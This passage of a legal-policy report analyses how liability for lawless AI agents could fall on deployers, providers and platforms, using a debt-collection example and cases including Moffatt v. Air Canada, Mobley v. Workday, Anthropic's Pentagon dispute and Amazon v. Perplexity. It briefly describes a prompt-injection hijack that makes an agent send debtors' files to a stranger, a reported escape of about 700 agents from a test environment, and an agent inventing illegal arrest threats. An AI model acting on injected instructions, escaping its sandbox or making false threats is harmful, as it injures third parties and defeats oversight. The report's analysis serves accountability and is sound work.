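Binding deployers also requires little new law. Debt collectors must already know the debt collection statute, and landlords must know housing law. Regulators already supervise many such trades, and they can do so without defining an AI agent or setting a computing threshold. Victims can also usually identify the deployer. The debtor in case A knows which firm is demanding her money, but she cannot find out which model wrote the message.

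Most trade laws only require the deployer to answer for violations, so a law-following duty could add steps the deployer must take before using an agent. The deployer might have to test the agent on its own tasks, limit the agent's permissions and connect it to the records that determine what is legal. A reasonable-care standard, unlike a knowledge standard, would cover a collector that never checked its agent, and would probably also cover case B.

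### Respondeat superior

The oldest legal model for this duty is respondeat superior, Latin for "let the superior answer". It makes an employer liable for torts its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the way to a customer, the cyclist can sue the delivery company, even if the company chose and trained the driver carefully.

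The doctrine has two main limits. First, the wrongdoer must be an employee. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, defines an employee as an agent whose principal controls or has the right to control how the agent does the work. A customer is therefore not usually liable for an independent plumber's carelessness. Second, the wrong must fall within the scope of employment. If a driver borrows the company van for a weekend trip and hits a cyclist, the company would normally escape liability because the driver was pursuing his own purpose.

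O'Keefe and colleagues cite several scholars, including Anat Lior, Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who would hold the principals of AI agents liable through a form of respondeat superior. They count developers, deployers and users as possible principals, so the doctrine does not by itself single out the deployer. But the deployer fits the employer's role best, because it assigns the agent's work, gives it instructions and can stop using it. The model provider is more like the college that trained the employee, although a provider that runs the model on its own computers has much more control over it than a college has over its graduates.

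Employers can be liable for work they don't know how to do, which weakens the objection that a deployer cannot control a system whose workings it cannot see. A hospital, for example, can be liable for a surgeon's mistake even if no manager could have performed the operation. In *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), Chang points out that under the Restatement a principal keeps the right of control even if it never exercises it, and that someone can be an agent while using professional judgment that the principal has no right to direct.

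Scope is harder to apply. In case A the agent threatened the debtor while doing the work the collector gave it, and the threat served the collector's interests, so a court would probably treat it as within scope. Suppose instead that a stranger hides an instruction in an email, and the agent obeys it and sends him the debtors' files. Reading email was part of the agent's job, but sending the files served only the stranger. Courts usually ask what the employee intended, but it is unclear what that would mean for a hijacked agent. A statute could avoid the problem by making the deployer liable for whatever the agent does with the permissions the deployer gave it. Such a rule would be stricter than the one for human employees, but it would give deployers a good reason to grant fewer permissions.

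### "The AI did it" as a defence

In California, a deployer also cannot defend itself by arguing that its agent caused the harm autonomously. Section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, added by a 2025 statute, AB 316, with effect from 1 January 2026, bars that defence for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Its definition of AI, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces, covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy, so it easily includes the collector's agent.

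AB 316 does not create a duty to prevent harm, so a plaintiff still has to prove her claim under another rule. The California Senate Judiciary Committee discussed the bill alongside one such rule, the state's existing principle that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, also still lets a defendant dispute causation and foreseeability and offer evidence that someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

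If the debtor in case A sued for negligence in California, the collector could not defend itself by saying the agent invented the threat. It could still argue that it had no reason to expect such a threat, or that the start-up and the model provider were more to blame. The first argument gets weaker as businesses learn how often models make false statements. If the collector made the second, the court would have to divide the fault among the companies, since AB 316 treats developers and users alike.

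A Canadian tribunal had dealt with a similar defence two years earlier. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund.

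In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

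Rivers reached this result without respondeat superior. He treated the chatbot as part of the website and found that the airline itself had failed to take reasonable care. This reasoning suits a system that gives customers information on a company's behalf better than an agent that acts on other people's systems. A careful deployer could also win under it, because the standard was reasonable care and Air Canada had offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked. The decision comes from a small-claims body, so it has limited weight as a precedent, and nobody had sued the company that supplied the chatbot.

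Neither AB 316 nor *Moffatt* explains what reasonable care with an agent would involve. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives more specific guidance in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026 for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The framework advises these organisations to assess the risks in advance and to limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. It also advises them to decide when a person must approve the agent's actions, to test and monitor the agent, and to give its users the information and training they need. It treats people as ultimately accountable for what agents do.

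The framework is voluntary and creates no liability of its own, but a court or regulator could use its recommendations to judge a deployer's conduct. A collector that required an employee to approve any message about legal consequences would have caught the threat in case A, if the employee read the message properly. The same check would not have helped in case B, where nothing in the message looked wrong.

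### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California shows what can go wrong when only deployers are liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

In this report's terms, the employers are deployers and Workday is closer to an agent provider. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, meaning a person or company that acts for the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected the argument that Workday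 was an employment agency, but found it plausible that its customers had delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that the software disadvantaged protected groups whether or not anyone intended this. Lin contrasted Workday's product with a spreadsheet that an employer might use to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because the employer would have made the decision.

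In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, and Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California's employment law, because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from the state, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

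Chang, who supports the theory, would make a vendor's liability depend on how much of the decision it takes over. The vendor should count as an agent if recruiters almost never override its software's recommendations, but not if they treat them as one consideration among several. In the first situation the vendor is in effect deciding, even if the recruiters have the final say on paper. Chang places *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in Georgia in May 2025, at the low end of this scale. A journalist had asked ChatGPT a question and realised within about an hour and a half that the answer was false, so the journalist had remained in charge of what to do with it. On this test, a company that supplies an AI agent to send messages without human review looks more like Workday than like OpenAI in *Walters*.

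Title VII binds the employers in *Mobley* whether or not Mobley sues them. But the case shows a weakness in relying on deployers alone. To sue the employers instead, Mobley would have had to bring more than 100 lawsuits, and each employer's records might have shown one rejected applicant and no pattern. Workday could compare results across all its customers. A statistical violation like this may be visible only to a company above the deployer in the supply chain.

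The agency theory also has limits. It depends on the words "any agent", and the debt collection statute has no equivalent phrase, although its reference to collecting "indirectly" might partly serve the same purpose. Chang argues that the theory does not reach a company that publishes an open-weight model if the employer runs the model itself, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher. The deployer would then be the only defendant. California's civil rights regulator has written a version of the theory into its employment rules. Since October 2025, the rules have defined an agent to include anyone who carries out an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, even through an automated system.

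### Usage policies and indemnities

Suppliers already use contracts to pass responsibility to deployers. Under Anthropic's usage policy, for example, customers agree not to use Claude for certain purposes. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy as one of three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude, along with the model's training and safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

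In case C the collector would probably breach such a policy, and the provider could close its account. The collector could then move to a less attentive provider. The debtors ordinarily cannot sue the collector for breaking its promise to the provider to obey the law, because they are not parties to that contract.

The contract cannot take away the debtors' rights against the provider either. Suppose a statute made both the collector and the start-up liable for illegal threats, and the collector had agreed to an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the start-up for any claims. A debtor who won $5,000 from the start-up would keep the money, and the start-up would try to recover it from the collector. If the collector had gone bankrupt, the start-up would bear the loss. The indemnity therefore affects which company finally pays if both are solvent, but not which companies the statute lets a victim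 pursue.

A business can sometimes limit its liability to its own customers by contract. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, which governs its dealings with passengers, but lost on that point because it never gave the tribunal the relevant text. A stranger whom the business's agent defrauds has no such contract with it.

Chang is comfortable leaving the final allocation to negotiation, and notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with more than 10,000 business customers. Negotiation is reasonable for a large employer with its own lawyers, but a small collector would have to accept standard terms. A provider that could shift every claim onto such customers would have less reason to improve its model. A legislature that wanted providers to pay for their own failures would have to restrict these indemnities.

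### What deployers can inspect, and what they can pay

A deployer that can neither inspect nor alter a model can still test what an agent does, restrict it or replace it. Deployers often say that they should not answer for such a model, but employers are in a similar position under employment law. They cannot read their employees' minds, but they can check references, supervise the work and dismiss people who break the rules. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers did not need to understand a new Claude model's internal workings to test it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, before approving the model for operational use they ran it on prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its behaviour with earlier baselines and human responses.

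The reply is less persuasive for a small business. Few collectors could run tests on that scale, and a rare failure might not appear in the tests they could afford. Replacing the agent may help little if the competing product runs on the same model. The comparison with employees also assumes that references exist. Deployers would need something similar from providers, such as the published failure rates discussed in the previous section, before a court could fairly blame them for choosing a bad model. The duty on deployers therefore works better alongside a duty on providers to disclose than in place of one.

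Small firms also may not be able to pay for the harm their agents cause, which weakens both compensation and deterrence. The usual remedy is to require insurance or a bond, as many US states do for debt collectors. Either can ensure that victims receive some money, but an insured firm has less to lose from a violation.

Whether insurance improves conduct depends on what the insurer knows. Suppose a collector's agent causes $20,000 of claims in an average year, and a monitoring tool that costs $5,000 a year would halve those claims. An uninsured collector would buy the tool, because it saves $10,000. A collector with full cover at a fixed premium would not, because the savings go to the insurer. The insurer could solve this by offering users of the tool a discount of more than $5,000, but only if it knew that the tool worked and could check who was using it.

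The cybersecurity example from the Cambridge workshop gives some reason to doubt that insurers would do this. It is an expert impression, not a measurement, and cyber insurance may have reduced losses in ways the experts overlooked. But agents could be harder to insure, because new models replace old ones so quickly that past claims may be a poor guide to future ones. Thousands of policyholders may also use the same model, so a single flaw could produce claims from all of them at once. Compulsory insurance is therefore better supported as a way to compensate victims than as a way to make agents obey the law.

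### When the deployer is the government

Liability is least effective when the deployer is a public body. In the United States, nobody can sue the federal government for damages without its consent. Congress has consented to many claims over torts by federal employees, but not to claims about decisions that involve policy discretion. Officials who violate someone's constitutional rights usually have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless the right was clearly established. Cities can be liable for their own policies, but the Supreme Court held in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) that the main federal civil rights statute does not make them liable merely because they employ the wrongdoer (respondeat superior).

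AI agents could widen these gaps. When a police officer conducts an illegal search, the victim often sues the officer because immunity makes the state so hard to sue. If an AI agent illegally searches someone's private messages and no particular official ordered the search, the victim may have no individual to sue and would still face the state's immunity.

Human officials can also refuse an illegal order, resign or report it, which is a check that liability does not provide. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that AI agents not disposed to obey the law would be much more likely than human employees to follow unlawful orders, and that a government staffed largely by such agents would be much more prone to abuse. They consider employer-style liability useful but too weak here, so they want the law to require that government AI agents be designed to obey the law and checked before deployment.

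Those checks depend on someone deciding what the law permits. If the agency decides, it judges its own conduct. If the supplier decides, through how it trains the model or its terms of sale, a private company gains some power over what a government can do.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 raised this question. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) allowed some intelligence work and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

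Both sides framed the dispute as a question of who should decide. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that military decisions belonged to the department and that his company had never objected to a particular operation. He based his case on safety, writing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible new forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said that the department needed unrestricted access for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

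The accusation of a veto had some basis in the negotiations. An under secretary, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. It also found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, alter or shut down a deployed model, or enforce the usage policy by technical means. The company therefore depended on the department to keep its promise after delivery.

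On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because his department had relied on two statutes. The California case went to Judge Lin, who was also hearing *Mobley*. On 27 August she ruled largely for Anthropic, holding that the government had illegally retaliated against it for its speech, denied it due process and violated one of the two statutes. She accepted that the department could choose its own supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected for the America First Policy Institute that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

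The government won the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under a 2018 supply chain law, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. The designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse updated *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in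 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it.

The dispute is an imperfect test of a law-following duty, because the department never claimed a right to use Claude illegally and Anthropic's two restrictions covered uses that might be legal. A supplier that refused only illegal orders could argue more convincingly that it was enforcing the public's rules rather than its own. But "all lawful uses" does not specify who decides whether a use is lawful, and a department that runs the model where its supplier cannot see the prompts will in practice decide for itself.

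A law-following model would sometimes disagree with the department's lawyers about what is legal and refuse to act. The appeals court's reasoning makes such refusals a risk for suppliers. According to Stanciuc, the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a model that refused an illegal order would do the same. If Congress wanted government agents to be law-following, it would have to prevent agencies from excluding suppliers over such refusals. It would also need a way to settle legal disagreements that let neither side decide alone, such as review by a court or an inspector general.

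## The case for binding agent providers and agent platforms

After delivering a model to the Pentagon, Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or shut the model down. The company that runs the software around a model can usually do both. In the debt collection example, the start-up that wrote the agent's standing instructions shares these powers with the agent platform.

### What the software around a model controls

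A language model only produces text. In case A, the model writes a request to use the email tool, the platform's software accepts it, and an email service delivers the false threat to the debtor. The platform could block any message that mentions arrest, or hold it until an employee has read it. A model provider that runs the model on its own computers generates the same text, but it may not know whether that text is a training exercise for new staff or an email about to be sent.

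An agent also needs someone's authority to act. It can write to debtors only if it can use the collector's email account, and take payments only if it has access to a bank or card processor. The platform holds the passwords or digital keys for these accounts and decides which ones the agent can use. If the start-up gives the agent no way to move money, the agent cannot take a payment the debtor never agreed to, however badly the model behaves.

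The platform's logs can show which tool the agent used, when, and on whose instructions. The debtor in case A and the debtors in case C receive the same kind of message, so a court could use a log that includes the collector's instructions to tell whether the collector ordered the threats or the agent invented them.

Finally, the platform can suspend one collector's agent without disturbing the others, and can do so within minutes of a complaint if someone is watching for complaints. A model provider that cuts off the start-up also cuts off every law-abiding collector that uses the start-up's product. A later section covers the experiments on how well such safeguards work.

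### Near the action, with fewer firms to supervise

Binding agent providers and platforms would cover more companies than binding model providers, but far fewer than binding deployers. Suppose 20 start-ups sold the agents in the earlier comparison of testing costs. At the same $50,000 a test, testing every agent would cost $1 million, compared with $250,000 for the models alone and $50 million for every collector. The extra $750,000 would pay for testing the agents as sold, including the instructions and tools that tests of the models alone would not cover.

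It is also fairer to expect legal knowledge from the start-up than from the model provider, because the start-up specialises. A company that sells agents only to debt collectors can learn one statute well and build its rules into the product. For example, it could make the agent ask for an up-to-date list of stop requests before sending anything. That would prevent the violation in case B if the collector kept the list properly. A platform that hosts agents for every trade has less of this advantage.

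An agent provider also sees many customers at once, as Workday does with job applications. If agents at 40 collectors start to mention arrest in the same week, the start-up can notice the pattern and correct the shared instructions. A duty would give it a reason to look for such patterns, which it has little commercial reason to do because the collectors, not the debtors, pay for the product.

### The AI AGENT Act

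The federal proposal closest to a duty at this level comes from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. His office released the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026, and he introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The details here come from the June draft, and Davis Wright Tremaine's (2026) analysis of the introduced version describes the same main parts.

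The draft gives users a right to appoint a "custodial user agent", a software agent they have expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on their behalf. The authorisation must be documented, limited in scope and revocable. A large online platform is a consumer service with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, such as a big marketplace or social network. These platforms must maintain an interface through which the agents can work.

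Before an agent can use that interface, its provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC may let providers register by attesting that they comply. The FTC or a recognised certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration, so an agent could apparently operate for months before anyone checks it. A certified provider is presumed to comply unless evidence shows otherwise. A certification body cannot belong to a single agent provider or large platform, or get most of its revenue from one.

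The Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* calls the agent's duties "fiduciary-like", meaning they resemble those of a trustee or someone else who manages another person's affairs. No contract, term of service or user consent can waive these duties.

| Duty of the agent in the June draft | Whom it mainly protects | Relation to obeying the law |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard the user's data | The user | Overlaps with privacy and security law |
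| Do not profit at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations | The user | Loyalty; covers an illegal act only if it hurts the user or goes against the user's wishes |
| Use the user's data only to provide the service, never for advertising or sale | The user | Loyalty, with some overlap with privacy law |
| Act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person | Not stated | Could include obeying the law |
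| Keep real-time records and show them to the user on request | The user | Provides evidence of violations |
| Do not pass authority to another company's agent unless the user specifically agrees and the same duties bind that agent | The user | Loyalty, but prevents evasion of any duty |

The draft imposes these duties on the agent and requires its provider to maintain reasonable measures to make it comply. Binding the provider as well answers the objection, raised at the Cambridge workshop, that duties on an agent deflect attention from the company behind it. The FTC can remove a provider from the register if its agent violates the duties. The draft is unclear about how many violations this takes, since one clause refers to an agent that "has violated" the duties, while another attributes violations to the provider only if they form a "pattern or practice".

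### Loyalty to the user and obedience to the law

None of the duties requires an agent to obey the law as such. The draft does not define "user". If the term includes businesses, and the collector's agent writes to debtors through a large social network, the agent breaches its duties in case A, because its invented threat exposes the collector to a lawsuit and is not what the collector expected. The draft would then treat the collector as the injured party, although the debtor received the threat.

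In case C the agent follows the collector's directions. The FTC could still argue that illegal threats foreseeably harm the collector, since debtors may sue, and that the collector cannot waive the duty by consenting. But this argument weakens as the risk of detection falls, so it fails for the violations an AI henchman is most likely to commit.

The duty of care might fill some of this gap, because an ordinarily prudent person usually obeys the law. But a fiduciary generally owes that care to the client, and a provider would argue that the draft follows the same pattern. The draft's enforcement rules also focus on users. Users can have records deleted, so the collector in case C could tell the agent to erase the evidence. When the FTC sets a fine, it must count each affected user as a separate violation. If "user" means the agent's customer, threats to 1,000 debtors would count as one violation.

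With a few amendments, the bill would require the agents it covers to follow the law. Congress could add a duty not to break specified laws, state that refusing an illegal order does not breach the duty to follow directions, and stop users from deleting records that might show a violation. The bill's existing system of registration, certification and removal from the register would be enough to support the new duty.

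Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the draft bill would still not divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authorisation. The firm's example is a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a much more expensive booking than the user expected. For harm to businesses and the government, the bill would only set up a group of federal agencies to develop proposals.

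When Warner introduced the bill, he cited an attack in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a service where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the bill's requirements on security and records are relevant to such an attack. However, agents in a company's internal test fall outside the draft's definition because they are not acting for a user who authorised them. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, called for new AI regulations at a hearing on 30 September and previewed a bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents.

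### Goodman's criticisms

Shortly before the draft was introduced, Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman examined it in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026). She supports its aim of giving consumers agents that work for them, but doubts that anyone can yet verify that an agent is faithful. The draft depends on reliable records, and she argues that there is no dependable account of why an agent acted. When several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to any one of them. She does not think these problems are fatal to the draft, because Congress could fund and push the development of auditing methods.

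She also doubts that an agent can know what its user wants. A shopper may care about price, quality, status and ethics, which can conflict. If the agent buys a product that earns its provider a commission, it may have favored the provider or misjudged the shopper, and an auditor would struggle to tell which.

Both problems are smaller for a law-following duty. An auditor can often see that a message contains an illegal threat without knowing why the agent wrote it. The debt collection statute is the same for every collector, so nobody has to infer it from a customer's past behaviour. An agent's reasons still matter for laws that depend on intent. Goodman's point about groups of agents also applies fully, because several agents may together break a law even though each did something legal.

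Goodman also makes a political criticism, that the registration system may assume more independence than the FTC now has. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. The FTC's lack of independence is more worrying for a law-following duty than for a shopping rule, because a president who could remove a provider from the register might use that power against a company whose agents refused government orders, much as the Pentagon acted against Anthropic.

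Finally, Goodman objects that the bill concentrates on commerce, so platforms could still favour their own interests in other areas, such as which communications they promote. She acknowledges that this limit helps the bill avoid the most serious free speech challenges.

### Agent IDs and refusal to deal

Under some proposals for law-following AI, banks, marketplaces and email services would refuse to deal with any agent that had not been shown to follow the law. To do this, they would need each agent to have an agent ID, a digital credential that identifies the agent and the company responsible for it. The ID could also include a certificate that the agent had passed a law-following test.

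In the debt collection example, the start-up would submit its agent for testing, and a certification body would issue a signed certificate. When the agent tried to send messages through a large email service, the service would check the signature, confirm that the certificate had not been withdrawn, and block the messages if either check failed. The approach is attractive for case C because a collector that buys a henchman gets much less for its money if the major email services and banks turn such agents away.

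Warner's draft contains most of the mechanisms needed to bind agent providers and platforms. It directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration, and for telling platforms immediately when a user withdraws an agent's authority. A large online platform may refuse an agent whose provider has not registered, or one that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". But the draft doesn't require platforms to refuse agents on the second ground, and registration shows only that the provider has promised loyalty to its users. A version meant to make agents obey the law would need a different certificate and, at least for risky services such as payments, a duty to refuse agents without one.

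An agent ID identifies who vouches for an agent, but it does not guarantee that the agent now running is the one that passed the test. The start-up could change the instructions afterwards, or the collector could use a certified agent's credential for a different agent. An agent can also avoid the check by operating an ordinary web browser through its user's account, which may look to the site like a person clicking. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill does not address this design, because it assumes that agents will connect through a separate interface.

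### Amazon v. Perplexity

A lawsuit about an agent of that design tests whether an agent provider is legally responsible for what a user authorised. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon sued to keep the Assistant out of its customers' accounts under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law.

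In March 2026 a federal district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, to apply while the case continued. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) explains that stays kept the injunction from taking effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then vacated it on 4 August.

*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the judges' reasoning. The federal statute applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges regarded the Assistant as a tool and held that its user was the person accessing Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. On the evidence before the court,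 those servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The California claim failed for the same reason.

The ruling is narrow because the judges considered only whether Amazon was likely to win on its hacking claims. They said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability "in other contexts, including tort claims", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the ruling leaves open the question of agents over which the developer has more control.

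The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon has since filed an amended complaint, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), alleging that what Perplexity's servers do differs from what the company told the appeals court. The decision depended on what those servers do, so different evidence about them could change the result. Amazon has also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store.

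The main lesson for a law-following duty is that a legislature should name the agent provider. A statute that prohibits an act and leaves courts to decide who performed it may bind only the user, even when the provider's servers determine each click. The ruling also gives companies a reason to design agents to avoid the legal test. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies that operate agents to avoid direct connections from their own servers to other companies' sites. The advice is sensible for a client, but where a connection starts has little to do with who could have prevented a violation. A duty based on control over the agent's instructions and permissions would be harder to avoid through design.

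Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says in McCarthy's article that providers may become the responsible party if they do enough to facilitate what users do, although nobody can yet say how much is enough. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. As he understands it, RMG supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and relayed their requests through its own network addresses to avoid being blocked. If courts instead leave responsibility with users, Amazon could try to enforce its terms of service against individual shoppers. The judges were uneasy about exposing shoppers to criminal liability for using an agent.

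The case does not settle who is responsible when an agent does something its user never requested, as in case A, because Perplexity's users wanted to shop on Amazon and the Assistant did what they asked. The dispute does show how hard it can be to know what a law-following agent should do. In March a court thought the Assistant was probably breaking the law, and in August a higher court disagreed. If the duty covered only clear and serious violations, providers would not have to predict such reversals. The duty should also exclude breaches of a website's terms of service. Otherwise, each large website could write rules that every agent had to follow as if they were law.

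### Who counts as an agent provider or platform

A statute that binds "agent platforms" would have to define which of an agent's many suppliers it covers. In the debt collection example, the platform hosts the agent and holds its permissions, but another company might supply the memory, a third the email tool and a fourth the logs. If supplying any tool is enough, every company that lets software send email through its service would count as an agent platform. If the statute covers only companies that supply everything, a platform could avoid it by buying its logging from another company.

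Warner's draft addresses this by focusing on the company closest to the user. It binds whoever "operates or offers" a custodial user agent, which clearly includes the start-up in the example if the collector counts as a user. The platform is a harder case because it runs the agent's software but does not sell the agent. The model provider would be bound if it sold its own agent, but probably not if it only licensed a model to the start-up. EU law also uses the idea of a provider that supplies a system under its own name, as the next section explains.

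A definition based on control would be more precise. The statute could bind any company that can stop an agent or change what it is permitted to do, and require each company to use the control it has. The start-up would answer for the agent's standing instructions, and the platform for enforcing permissions and keeping logs. An email service that only delivers messages would have to check an agent's ID if the law required it, but would have no other duty. Companies would still argue about who controlled what, but their contracts and logs would provide evidence.

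### Agents with no platform

Some agents have no provider or platform separate from the user. A collector with a competent programmer could download an open-weight model and free agent software, connect them to its email account and run everything on its own computer. Only the collector would hold the permissions and logs or be able to stop the agent. A duty on agent providers would then fall on the collector, which in case C is the company that wants to break the law.

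The June draft covers such arrangements by treating a user who runs their own agent as a provider. A hobbyist who wrote an agent to compare shoe prices on a large marketplace would therefore have to register with the FTC before using the official interface. The collector could avoid registering by having its agent operate a browser, so the rule burdens honest users most. The draft is also unclear about volunteers who publish agent software for free. They arguably "offer" an agent, but they cannot monitor or stop the copies other people run.

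The case for binding commercial providers holds despite this gap, just as the case for safety rules for car manufacturers holds even though some people build their own cars. The gap matters more for deliberate lawbreaking than for accidents, because a collector that only wants reliable reminders will usually find it easier to buy a product. Banks and email services could narrow the gap by refusing service, since even a home-made agent needs them to reach other people.

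### Whether gatekeeping would entrench large firms

Testing, registration and logging cost money, and a large company can spread the cost over more customers. An annual compliance bill of $500,000 would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $1 million, but 0.05 per cent for a company that earns $1 billion. Self-attestation would reduce the cost but make registration weaker evidence that an agent obeys the law.

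The power to refuse agents carries a different risk, because a platform may compete with the agents it screens. Amazon has its own assistant, Alexa, and a duty to keep out lawless agents would give it a respectable excuse to keep out rivals. Amazon's block on Muse suggests that even an agent from a company as large as Meta isn't guaranteed access.

Warner's draft contains several protections against this. Platforms must admit registered agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and must offer competing agents access equivalent to what their own agents get. They can set security standards and charge for heavy use, but the fees must be proportionate to their costs and risks. A platform that denies access on security grounds must report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider time (provisionally 14 days) to fix the problem, and the provider can appeal.

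These protections may be too slow for a small company. The platform can keep the agent out while the provider fixes the problem, and the draft sets no deadline for the appeal. The FTC can restore access only if the denial was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform submitted. A start-up whose only product shops on Amazon could run out of money before it won its appeal. A law-following version of the bill could reduce this risk by letting an independent body decide whether an agent passes, so that platforms would only check the certificate. Platforms would still need to be able to block an agent immediately during an attack, but the bill could require them to justify the block to the FTC within days or restore access.

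## The case for dividing the duty by role: the EU AI Act

None of the companies in the debt collection example could prevent all three violations alone. The model provider cannot see the collector's letters, the collector cannot retrain the model, and the start-up needs information from both. A legislature could give each company duties that match what it knows and controls, and require the companies to give each other the information they need.

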